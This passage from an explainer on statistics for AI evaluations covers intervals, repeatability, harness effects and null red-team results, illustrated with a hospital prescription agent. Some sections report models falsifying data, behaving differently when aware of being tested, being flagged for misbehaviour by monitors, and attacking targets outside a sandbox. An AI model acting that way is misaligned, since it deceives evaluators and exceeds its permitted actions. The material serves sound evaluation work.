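Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, and ω² is the variance, across questions, of the gap between the two models' expected scores. Setting z₁ = 1.96 allows a 5% chance of seeing a difference where there is none, and z₂ = 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of δ. With ω² = 1/9 and no variation between answers, detecting a difference of 3 points takes about 969 questions. With the variance from the example of agents A and B, detecting 2 points takes about 650 patient-nights, so a test with 600 is about the right size. Detecting 1 point would take about 2,600.

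Comparing many systems at once also makes it more likely that some differences will appear significant by chance. Nine equally good models form 36 pairs, of which about two would be expected to differ "significantly" at the 5% level. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, corrected for this when reanalysing a public ranking of nine models on MMLU, a large test of general knowledge. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant.

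### Two failures in fifty trials

Miller's formulas rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent values approximately follows a bell curve. The approximation can be poor when there are few cases or the rate is close to 0 or 1. Suppose a red team tries 50 times to get a dangerous dose out of the agent and succeeds twice. The rate is 4%, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points, and the usual 95% interval runs from −1.4% to 9.4%.

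Readers will at least notice that a negative failure rate is impossible. The upper end of the interval, 9.4%, is the more dangerous mistake because it looks plausible. If the true rate were 9.4%, the red team would still see two or fewer failures in 50 trials about 14% of the time, which is far too often to rule that rate out.

The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, avoids both problems. It includes every true rate that would make the observed result unsurprising, and it calculates the standard error from each of those possible rates instead of from the observed one. With z = 1.96, its ends are

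[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 2 failures in 50, this method gives an interval of 1.1% to 13.5%. The interval correctly extends further above 4% than below it, since the true rate can be far above 4% but not far below it. The hospital's worst plausible case rises from about one dangerous proposal in eleven to more than one in eight.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluators should stop using the usual formula on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. Such tests are common, and one widely used mathematics competition has only 15 problems. Tests are often this small because good questions are expensive. A set of 510 contracts labelled by lawyers cost about $2 million.

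A simulation measured how badly the usual formula for a 95% interval does, using tests with known success rates. It drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1 and, for each rate, generated 200 tests each of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, or 80,000 tests in all. With 100 questions, the usual interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and it did so even less often on smaller tests. Bootstrap intervals, which come from redrawing the data many times at random, were also too narrow. The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian interval did well even on very small tests.

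The drop from 95% to 92.5% is an average over all possible rates, but the usual interval does much worse at rates close to zero, which are the ones safety tests mostly deal with. If an agent's true failure rate is 2% and the test has 50 trials, the usual interval contains the true rate only about 64% of the time, mainly because 36% of such tests find no failures and the formula then gives an interval from 0% to 0%. The Wilson interval contains the true rate about 92% of the time, slightly less than the stated 95%.

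Bowyer and colleagues also simulated clustered questions and paired comparisons. For clustered questions, only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups reached the right coverage at every size. This result is weaker than it looks because the method assumed the same distribution of success rates and difficulties that had generated the data. An interval built on exactly the right assumptions will have the right coverage on average, more or less by definition. However, when they repeated the simulations with mismatched assumptions, the Bayesian intervals generally still did no worse than the usual ones.

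The dispute with Miller mostly disappears once the size of the test is clear. Bowyer and colleagues agree that the usual formula works with thousands of questions, and Miller recommends about a thousand. *QuantEval* (2026), a set of finance tests, follows both by using the usual formula for its 660 and 855 questions and Wilson intervals for a part with 60. The software package in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports no statistics for fewer than 15 cases. This is stricter than the simulations require, but a hospital loses little by not treating 14 cases as statistical evidence.

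### This benchmark or similar questions?

An interval also depends on which quantity the score is meant to estimate. NIST addresses this in AI 800-3, a February 2026 report by Keller and colleagues. As NIST's *New Report* explains, evaluators usually publish one accuracy figure without saying whether they mean benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the whole population of similar questions.

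The best estimate may be the same for both, but the interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it also has to allow for the luck of which questions ended up in the test. In Miller's notation, the variance of benchmark accuracy is only W/(nK), with no B. For a test of 200 questions with Miller's evenly spread difficulties, the 95% margins in percentage points would be:

| Answers per question | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
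|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±5.7 | ±6.9 |
| 5 | ±2.5 | ±4.7 |
| 100 | ±0.6 | ±4.0 |

With 100 answers per question, an evaluator knows almost exactly how the model does on these 200 questions but learns little more about how it would do on others. NIST found that some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A vendor could therefore truthfully announce a significant lead on a benchmark even though a hospital would have no good reason to expect the same lead on its own cases.

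NIST leaves the choice to the evaluator. A hospital nearly always wants generalized accuracy, since it will never see the test cases again. However, the wider interval assumes that the questions resemble a random sample from some population. Patient-nights drawn from last year's records meet that assumption, but most benchmarks use questions that somebody wrote or picked, and Miller calls the population behind them hypothetical.

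For generalized accuracy, NIST also recommends generalized linear mixed models, which other fields have used for a long time. In a simple version, the log-odds that a model answers a question correctly are the model's ability minus the question's difficulty:

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

The difficulties are unknown, so the method estimates them together with the abilities, usually on the assumption that they follow a bell curve. This extra structure gives narrower intervals from the same data. Evaluators can check the assumption to some extent, but if it is wrong, the intervals can be too narrow.

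NIST tried the method on 22 leading models and three benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the mixed model's estimates of generalized accuracy were close to the simple averages and had the narrowest intervals. The method also showed that chemistry questions were especially hard for these models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to which questions the models got wrong.

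The split between B and W may be the most useful part for a buyer. A set of models averaged about 83% on two groups of tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, one about tables of penguins and one about logical fallacies. The models were more consistent from one attempt to the next on the penguin questions, and more of the variation was between questions. If the hospital's agent behaved like this, its failures would be concentrated in certain kinds of case, and the hospital could send those cases to a pharmacist. It couldn't do this if the failures occurred at random across all cases.

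*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) separates noise in an agent's execution from differences between tasks, and applies this to measures such as the chance of succeeding on all of k attempts. The distinction matters even more when the agent has to be right every night. If an agent is right on 98% of patient-nights and its errors are random and independent, a patient who stays for 30 nights has only about a 55% chance (0.98^30) of having no errors. If the agent instead always fails for the same 2% of patients, the other 98% have no errors.

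### Pooling small groups

The UK AI Security Institute has developed a method, *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), for tests that are too expensive to run often. The institute reports that a single task for an AI agent can cost hundreds of dollars. *HiBayES* uses the same family of statistical models as NIST, with levels for repeated runs, questions, subject areas and the AI models themselves. The method is Bayesian, so it starts from a prior, a distribution that describes which values are plausible before the test, and updates it with the results.

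The levels make partial pooling possible. Suppose the agent fails on 4% of all cases but on 1 of the 5 cases that involve lithium. A separate analysis would put the failure rate for lithium at 20%, on almost no evidence. Partial pooling moves that estimate towards 4%, and moves it further the more similar the results are across the other drugs. If the other drugs count for as much as 20 extra lithium cases with a 4% failure rate, the estimate becomes (1 + 0.8) / (5 + 20), or about 7%.

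Pooling usually gives better estimates, but in safety work it can make the early warning of a real problem look milder, as it would here if lithium really is the one drug that the agent mishandles. The hospital should use the 7% for planning and still have a pharmacist write more lithium cases.

A Bayesian result also suits decisions about thresholds. Luettgau and colleagues imagine a developer that starts to worry when a model answers 25% of the questions on a dangerous subject correctly, and point out that few people would call 24.9% harmless and 25.1% risky. The developer can instead ask how probable it is that the true rate is above 25%. Suppose the hospital will accept a failure rate of at most 5%, and the red team has had 2 successes in 50 trials. The observed rate of 4% is within the limit, but with a prior that treats all rates as equally likely, the probability that the true rate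 is above 5% is 53%.

That figure depends on the prior. If earlier tests of similar agents justify a prior centred on 5% and equivalent to 20 cases, the probability falls to 32%. Evaluators who use the method should publish the prior and show the result under at least one other, because a vendor that chooses its prior in private can pick one that favours the result it wants.

*HiBayES*, the UK AI Security Institute's shorter account of the work, describes three trials of the method. In a comparison of two models, the method gave much the same differences as ordinary statistics. Its advantage was clearer on GAIA, a benchmark for agents, where models solved some tasks every time and others never. The abstract of *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* reports a direct comparison of four methods. When the amount of data changed, hierarchical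 Bayesian estimates of how much extra reasoning helps an agent moved a quarter as much as estimates from a bootstrap that resampled whole groups.

Evaluators should avoid the rule, recommended by Luettgau and colleagues, that two quantities can be inferred to be equivalent if their intervals fully overlap. Two tests with five cases each will often have wide intervals that overlap almost completely because there is so little data. To show that two agents are equally safe, evaluators need an interval for the difference between them that is narrow enough to exclude any gap that matters.

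### Errors that more trials do not remove

All these intervals describe only sampling error, the part of the uncertainty that comes from chance. Systematic error, like that of the faulty hospital scale, shifts every repetition in the same direction. Suppose the vendor leaves out all patients with no recorded weight and measures a failure rate of 3%, while the rate for all patients is 5%. With 600 cases, the 95% interval is about 1.6% to 4.4%. With 60,000 cases, it is 2.9% to 3.1%. The larger test is still off by two percentage points, and it is more misleading because its narrow interval makes the result look more reliable.

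Judge error and flaws in the software that runs a test work in the same way. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on BrowseComp, a test of web research, from 74.72% to 74.01% after a better detection program found nine more answers that the model had reached by unintended routes. The change is well within the sampling error for a test of this size, roughly ±2.4 points, but repeating the original test a thousand times would not have revealed the problem.

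More trials don't make a test valid. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Validity* points out that they make a score such as 430 out of 500 more precise without showing that the model "has strong reasoning ability".

No formula covers such errors, so a report can at best list them, estimate the ones it can and state which ones the interval leaves out. *When Text Misleads* (2026) does this in a few lines. It computes its intervals by resampling whole dialogues, because several questions can belong to one dialogue, and states that the intervals do not cover other ways of building or labelling the test. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) compares models with people on 37 questions about detective stories. Its best estimate is that GPT-5 is at the 98th percentile of human performance. After allowing for the small number of questions, the variation between runs and a sample of only five people, the paper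 reports with 95% confidence that GPT-5 is at the 86th percentile or higher.

Without any extra testing, the hospital could report more than "4%" for its agent: "We ran the agent once on each of 600 patient-nights drawn at random from last year's records. It made a dangerous proposal on 24 of them (4.0%, 95% Wilson interval 2.7% to 5.9%). The interval accounts for the choice of nights and the variation between runs, but not for scorers' mistakes or changes in our patients since last year."

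### What system cards report

Developers' own reports are uneven in how they present uncertainty. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 95% intervals for how often the model refused a fixed set of jailbreaks. For image inputs, it describes a decline in one category as not statistically significant. But a table on simulated office work gives Astra's rate of leaking data as 4.3% without a policy that tells it when to ask for approval, and 4.5% with it. The table doesn't include intervals or the number of runs, so a reader can't tell whether the policy made any difference.

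Counts are a good substitute for an interval because readers can calculate one from them. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with Astra and with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitoring program flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, which OpenAI reports as 53% fewer. Assuming the flags are independent, the 95% interval is about 30% to 69% fewer. Astra very probably did better in this simulation, but it is less certain that it halved serious misbehaviour.

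OpenAI also checked for one possible systematic error, that Astra behaved well because it was aware of being tested. Its written reasoning showed such awareness in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model can be aware of a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

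The outside evaluators quoted in the card are more open about systematic error. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, a rate of 0.17% with a 95% interval of about 0.11% to 0.27%. But across Apollo's tests, Astra voiced awareness of being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and it concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction. Reporting only the rate and its narrow interval would have made the evidence look stronger than Apollo judged it to be.

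In September 2026, OpenAI also corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, nineteen days after publishing them, because it found it had run the test with a wrong setting. The card's change log records the correction and its date, which is good practice, but the table of corrected scores has no intervals. Astra leads its predecessor by 4.2 points on the version for clinicians and by 1.3 on the general one. OpenAI says the general version is close to the point where noise hides further progress, so an interval matters more for the 1.3-point lead than for most numbers in the card.

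Anthropic describes the gap in factual accuracy between Claude Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5 as "within error bars". Readers can interpret this only if they know whether the bars show one standard error or a 95% interval, and whether the comparison was paired.

An unofficial summary of Anthropic's card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview gives enough detail to estimate the uncertainty of some scores. According to its chapter on capabilities, *Section 6*, the model averaged 82% on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, over 445 trials, with five attempts at each of 89 tasks. If all the trials were independent, the 95% margin would be ±3.6 points. If all five attempts at a task always had the same outcome, it would be ±8.0 points. The actual margin is somewhere between the two. The score rose to 92.1% after repairs to the test and a longer time limit, a larger change than either margin.

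The choice of analysis can matter just as much. *Section 2* of the same summary, on risk evaluations, describes how Anthropic measured whether its models were improving faster than before. It compared the slope of a trend line before and after a breakpoint. The estimated speed-up ranged from a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where Anthropic put the breakpoint. Anthropic was right to report the whole range, because an interval around any single slope would have hidden most of the uncertainty.

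## Why does the same evaluation give different results when repeated?

A confidence interval allows only for chance, but repeated results often differ by more than chance would explain. The vendor of the prescription agent counted 30 dangerous proposals in 500 difficult cases. If the hospital ran the agent on the same 500 cases and counted 55, chance would be a poor explanation, because it would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. Something else must differ between the two tests, even if both teams believe they followed the same protocol.

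*Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists several possible causes: the way models sample their answers, the hardware, randomness in the test environment and the evaluation procedure. Model updates, leaked questions and human testers can also change the results. These causes have different remedies, so it helps to know which one is responsible.

### Random sampling

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. A different draw early in an answer can change everything after it. For example, an agent may open a patient's laboratory results first in one run and the prescriptions first in the next, and arrive at a different dose.

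Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured how much this matters on questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote 136 families of four closely related questions, 544 in all, and had 18 models answer each question six times. They used the six answers to calculate the chance of being right on all four of four tries. A model with five right answers out of six scores 83% on a single try but only 33% on four, because only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four of its six answers leave out the wrong one. Multiplying the four-try figures for the four questions in a family gives the chance that all 16 answers are right.

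The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on one try, but averaged 86% when a question counted only if all 16 tries were correct. Claude Opus 5.5's score fell from 91% to 63%.

Randomness explains only part of that drop. If GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the 18, failed independently on 2.2% of tries, it would get all 16 right only about 70% of the time. It did so 92% of the time, because it got a few questions wrong nearly every time and the rest almost always right. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model never got right. The other half came from questions it got right on some tries, and only this half is a problem of repeatability. The researchers kept only questions that at least one older model had failed, so the scores don't show how often models fail on easy questions in general.

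Agents have more opportunities to diverge because they take many steps. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each task in two benchmarks. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve web browsing and files, and 26 from τ-bench, in which the agent handles requests to an airline's customer service. If p is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, the consistency score for that task is

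(2p − 1)²

Five successes in five runs give a consistency score of 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, since an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent.

Consistency was low across all 15 models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways of solving a task and so vary more between runs. Agents mostly chose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, which makes their actions harder to audit.

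Running a test several times measures this variation but does not remove it. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) helped maintain inspect_evals, a public collection of more than 70 evaluations created with the UK AI Security Institute. In *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, they use Miller's two parts of the variance to choose the number of runs. They run 100 questions ten times each and estimate when more answers per question stop adding much precision.

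### Rounding errors at temperature zero

Repeated runs often differ even at temperature zero, when the software always takes the most probable token. This happens because computers round numbers, and the order in which they add them affects the result. For example, on a machine that keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

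A provider's server handles requests from many customers in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which numbers are added, which slightly changes the results. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference is enough to change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer follows from that token. The hospital's agent might therefore answer differently at noon than at three in the morning, when the server has fewer requests.

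Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero to rule out sampling as a source of variation. They still found a lot of variation, but their experiment can't show how much of it was due to rounding. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, don't let users set the temperature, so they ran at their default settings. Web pages may also have changed between runs of the GAIA tasks.

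A team that runs a model on its own computers can fix the batch size and use software that always adds numbers in the same order, though this usually slows the model down. A customer who uses the model through a provider's servers can only repeat the test and measure how much the results vary.

### Wording, settings and harness

Small changes in wording can change an evaluation's results even when the meaning stays the same. Rabanser and colleagues had a language model write five paraphrases of each task's instructions, then compared models' accuracy on the paraphrases and the original text. Accuracy fell for some models and held steady for others, and the latest models did somewhat better.

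In one of Kelly and colleagues' families of questions, which tested spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The models got it wrong in 78 of 108 tries, compared with 11 of 324 for the other three variants combined, even though the researchers had checked that all four followed the same logic. An evaluator who wrote only the hard variant would have concluded that most of these models lacked a skill they usually had.

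The harness can have a much larger effect than the wording. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, lists a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra, from a run that used a harness adapted to OpenAI's models. In the standard harness, the same model scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

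The two harnesses differ in what the model can remember. The standard one lets it carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted one preserves its reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for an earlier model in both:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
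| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning raised scores a lot in the standard harness. In the adapted harness, scores at different reasoning levels differ by about a point in no particular order, which looks like noise. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the model scored 96.7% in the adapted harness with reasoning switched off, 34 points above its best result in the standard one.

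*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official list had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with two settings enabled, one that retained its reasoning and one that condensed its conversations. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that official scores use a standard approach without provider-specific settings so that comparisons are fair.

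Both positions are reasonable because the two scores serve different purposes. The adapted harness is more relevant to a buyer who will use OpenAI's own tools, while a researcher comparing models from several companies needs to test them all under the same conditions. Comparing scores from different harnesses is a mistake. News reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on the adapted harness with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard one, and TNW admits it did so too. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, a smaller but still huge improvement.

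Evaluators can remove this cause almost entirely by publishing the prompts, settings and harness code, but many don't. When volunteers add a benchmark to inspect_evals, they check that leading models score within 5% of the published result. Abbas and colleagues report that larger deviations are fairly common because the original papers leave out details such as the temperature. Chance may also explain some of the deviations, since volunteers short of money test a random subset, spending at most $100 or using 10% to 20% of the data. With 100 questions and a true score of 80%, even a perfect copy of the test would give a result more than five percentage points too high or too low about one time in five.

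### Judges and answer keys that change

Replacing the judge between two runs can change the result, because judges can classify the same answers differently. Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 classify the failures in their study, then repeated the work with Gemini 4 Carbon. The two judges gave the same main cause for 84% of 1,492 failures. Fable attributed 73% of the failures to errors in visual perception and Gemini 72%, but Fable classed 40% as near misses and Gemini 32%. If Fable had scored last year's model and Gemini this year's, the share of near misses would seem to have fallen by a fifth, even if the two models failed in the same ways.

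Results also change when faulty tasks are removed from a benchmark. Earlier researchers found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, including wrong answers recorded as correct and ambiguous instructions. When Rabanser and colleagues dropped those tasks, accuracy rose significantly for all the models. A "τ-bench airline" score can therefore be based on either 50 tasks or 26, and the two are not comparable.

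A team can address this by storing every answer, having the old and new judges score the same ones, and reporting the difference. This takes fewer resources than rerunning the whole test on older models, which Anthropic did when it replaced a grader.

### Models that change or disappear

Customers usually ask for a model by name, and the provider decides which version that name refers to. Pinning means asking for one dated version instead. OpenAI promises not to change a pinned version in ways that affect its outputs, but Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* that nobody has yet shown how far that promise holds.

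Providers also redirect requests from one model to another. Google withdrew Gemini 3.5 Flash while Kelly and colleagues were doing their study, and sent requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. The researchers, who work at Google, knew about the switch and left the older model out. A team that didn't know could have published the newer model's score under the older model's name.

The system around a model can also change. A provider could, for example, adjust a safety filter overnight without changing the model. Claude Opus 5.5's safety filters blocked 1.6% of its answers to these harmless questions, which lowered its score for getting all 16 tries right from 67% to 63%.

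Sometimes the tested version never goes on sale. ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 that used more computation per answer than the released product could, and warned users not to expect identical results.

For these reasons, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change. Someone then has to notice the change, so the hospital could run its agent every week on 200 patient-nights newly drawn from old records. If the agent normally fails on 4% of them, an alarm set at 14 failures would go off by mistake in about 3% of weeks, or once or twice a year. If an update doubled the failure rate to 8%, the alarm would have about a 74% chance of catching it in the first week. A small deterioration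 would take much longer to detect.

### An attempt to rerun published studies

Angermeir and colleagues tested how well published results can be reproduced when several of these causes act at once. They collected 85 papers reporting experiments with language models from two leading software engineering conferences held in 2024. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models, and 18 of the 69 seemed to come with complete code and data, but the researchers could get the code to work for only five. They repeated each experiment up to 30 times, or until they had spent about $500, and checked whether the published numbers fell within the 95% range of their own.

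| Task | Published results that held up | Example: published figure | 95% range of reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating code into other programming languages | None | 79.9% | 45.6% to 55.3% |
| Summarising code | None | 16.4 | 14.5 to 15.5 |
| Writing search patterns from descriptions | 5 of 26 | 11.8 | 7.5 to 9.2 |
| Finding vulnerabilities in code | About two-thirds | 75.2% | 53.1% to 81.5% |
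| Sorting the entries in system logs | 25 of 32 | 0.953 | 0.952 to 0.953 |

None of the five studies could be called fully reproducible, and two were partly reproducible. The study on vulnerabilities did well largely because its results varied so much. For one set-up, precision (the share of flagged pieces of code that really were vulnerable) ranged from 50% to 82% over the 30 runs, so almost any published figure would have fit. Accuracy for the same set-up stayed between 50% and 54%.

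When rerun, the code translation study fell at least 24 points short of its published results, and the cause can't be determined from the reruns. The paper didn't specify which version of GPT-4 it used, so Angermeir and colleagues had to choose one. They also had to rebuild the software that ran the translated programs. They didn't ask the original researchers for help because they wanted to keep the reruns independent. This was a fair test of what the papers had published, but contacting the researchers might have explained some of the gaps.

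Most of the 85 papers never reached the rerun stage. Thirty-five provided no code or data, and another 15 provided too little to use. Eight didn't name the model. Five of the 18 that looked promising depended on models that OpenAI had since withdrawn, a problem the rerunning team could not fix.

Half of the papers with ACM's badge for reusable materials no longer met its requirements a year later. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025), an analysis of 640 papers, also found that badges do not guarantee that the code runs. These studies all cover programming, where sharing code is normal, so safety tests with secret prompts are unlikely to be easier to reproduce.

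### Leaked questions

If a test's questions get into a model's training data, a later version can score higher under the same protocol. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the training data for the o3 preview included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. The released o3 was not trained directly on that dataset, but ARC Prize thought it was likely to have had some indirect exposure because the benchmark was public.

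The possible size of the effect is easy to calculate. If a share c of the questions has leaked and the model gets all of those right, while its true score is a, then

measured score = c + (1 − c) × a

If a model's true score is 70% but it has memorised the answers to a fifth of the questions because they leaked, it scores 76%. Repeating the test won't expose the problem, because the model gives the memorised answers every time. The leak therefore makes the score more repeatable but less valid.

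Keeping questions private helps here, though pinning and logging again do not. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their questions and kept 432 private. Abbas and colleagues complain that every research group restricts access to such private sets differently. An agent with web access can also look up a published answer during the test, even if the answer wasn't in its training data.

### Live environments

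An agent that works with websites, databases or hospital records can get different results because their contents have changed since the last run. The agent may have made some of those changes itself. If it cancels a prescription in the first run and nobody restores it, the second run begins with a different patient record.

Rabanser and colleagues made agents' tools fail with a probability of 20% and, separately, changed details such as date formats and the order of database fields. Most models kept nearly all of their accuracy. Oddly, some handled a broken tool better than a rephrased instruction. The tests covered only a few of the changes that agents meet in practice, and the researchers used one harness for each benchmark.

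A team can remove this cause by restoring a saved copy of the environment before every run, which the hospital can do with last year's records. But tests on a frozen copy won't show what happens when the laboratory changes its units. It makes sense to compare versions of the agent on the frozen copy, then deliberately vary the copy to find out what makes the agent fail.

### Human testers

People differ more than programs do, even on simple work. Kelly and colleagues gave 315 of their easy questions to four people each, who typically needed a minute and a half. Individual answers were right 80% of the time, but all four people were right on only half of the questions. Red teaming takes more skill and imagination than answering these questions, so testers probably differ more.

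Having each tester make more attempts doesn't remove the variation that comes from who the testers are. If testers' individual success rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the average of four testers has a standard error of 5 points from the choice of testers alone, whether each makes ten attempts or a thousand. Testers also remember what worked on the last version, so a new version may look weaker than it is.

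The hospital can reduce the problem by having the same people attack both versions, with half of them starting on the new one. It should also report each tester's results separately. If one pharmacist found seven of the nine faults, a second red team without that pharmacist might find three and conclude that the agent had improved.

### What pinning and logging can fix

The causes differ in how much a careful team can do about them, and in what anyone can still check after the provider has withdrawn the model:

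| Cause | What the team can do | Once the model is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Measure it with repeated runs | Only the stored answers can be analysed |
| Rounding errors | Remove them on its own computers, otherwise measure them | Same as for sampling |
| Wording, settings and harness | Remove the differences by fixing and publishing everything | Nobody can try another prompt or harness |
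| Changed judge or answer key | Remove the difference by rescoring stored answers | Rescoring still works |
| Model updates | Pin the version and watch for changes | Nobody can repeat the test |
| Leaked questions | Keep questions sealed and compare with published ones | Nobody can try fresh questions |
| Live environment | Restore a saved copy before each run | The copy can still test a successor |
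| Human testers | Use several, and the same ones for each version | Their attacks can be retried only on other models |

Full logs are worth more than their modest cost because stored answers remain available after the model is gone. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) gives another reason to keep them. The researchers read complete records of the τ-bench runs and learned that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, which the final scores would not have shown.

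Logs only show how a model responded to the inputs it was given, so inspectors can't use them to test new ones after the model is withdrawn. Providers could keep withdrawn versions for inspectors to run, and regulators could require this for models that important safety claims rely on. Until then, a hospital that learns its model will soon be withdrawn should run the old and new versions on the same cases before it loses access.

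### Agreement between different tests

Agreement between different tests arguably matters more than exact repetition, because a rerun can repeat the original mistake. Kelly et al. and Rabanser et al. used different tasks, models and measures, and both found that models often fail at things they can do. Their agreement is more convincing than a perfect rerun of either study would be. A conclusion can also hold when the exact figures can't be reproduced. In the study of search patterns, most of the published figures fell outside the range of the reruns, but the reruns showed the same trends.

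In the study of code summaries, however, the conclusion changed too. The new method had beaten the older one in the original paper, but in the reruns it did worse on two of the three programming languages.

Disagreements between tests are also hard to interpret. Rabanser and colleagues found only small gains in reliability over 24 months of new models. Kelly and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 got all 16 tries right 74% of the time, compared with 50% for Fable 5.1, released about ten weeks earlier. The newest models may really be more reliable, or reliability may improve faster on easy questions than on work with tools. Finding out would require running the new models on the older study's tasks, which is possible only if somebody can repeat that test.

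Some errors can be found only when others can check the working. Four outside readers found a mistake in how an early version of the paper by Rabanser and colleagues calculated consistency. A separate study using a different measure would not have revealed it.

Other people need to be able to rerun an evaluation closely enough to explain a difference in results, even if the answers aren't worded the same way each time. The vendor counted 30 failures and the hospital counted 55, so the hospital could start by having its pharmacists score the vendor's stored answers. If they also count about 55, the two teams disagree about what is dangerous. If they count about 30, the hospital can run the agent again in the vendor's harness, then with the vendor's settings, changing one thing at a time until the two results roughly match.

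## What does it show when a red team finds nothing?

If a red team gets the hospital's agent to propose one fatal dose, it has proved that the agent can do so, however many safe proposals follow. If the team finds no dangerous proposal, the agent may have no serious fault, or the team may have missed one. Which is more likely depends on how hard and how well the team looked, so a null result (a test that finds no failure of the kind it looked for) means little to a reader who knows nothing about the search.

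Two tests of whether GPT-6 Astra stays within the limits of a task gave different results. OpenAI gave the model very difficult hacking exercises and placed an easier target nearby that it had no permission to attack. At the highest reasoning effort, Astra never mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55.4% of runs. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise, such as trying to get harmful code into other people's software.

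When the institute's instructions ruled out internet use more clearly, the count fell to 2 in 500. A team that ran this version only 100 times would have had about a 67% chance of seeing no violations. OpenAI warns that its own result of zero is limited evidence about other tasks, because the test involved only two planted targets.

### The zero-failure bound

For trials drawn at random, it is possible to calculate what a clean result rules out. If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all n trials are clean is (1 − p)^n. A failure rate becomes hard to believe once it would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still believable:

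p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call it the rule of three.

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 600 | 0.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

If pharmacists find no dangerous proposal in 300 random patient-nights, the true rate could still be 1%, or an average of two dangerous proposals per night in a hospital with 200 patients. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 patient-nights without one. At five minutes per judgement, two scorers would need a combined 5,000 hours, or about three years of one person's full-time work.

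Related trials weaken the bound. If the 300 cases were ten variations on each of 30 patients, with a correlation of 0.1 between variations on the same patient, they would provide as much information as about 158 independent cases, and the bound would rise from 1% to 1.9%.

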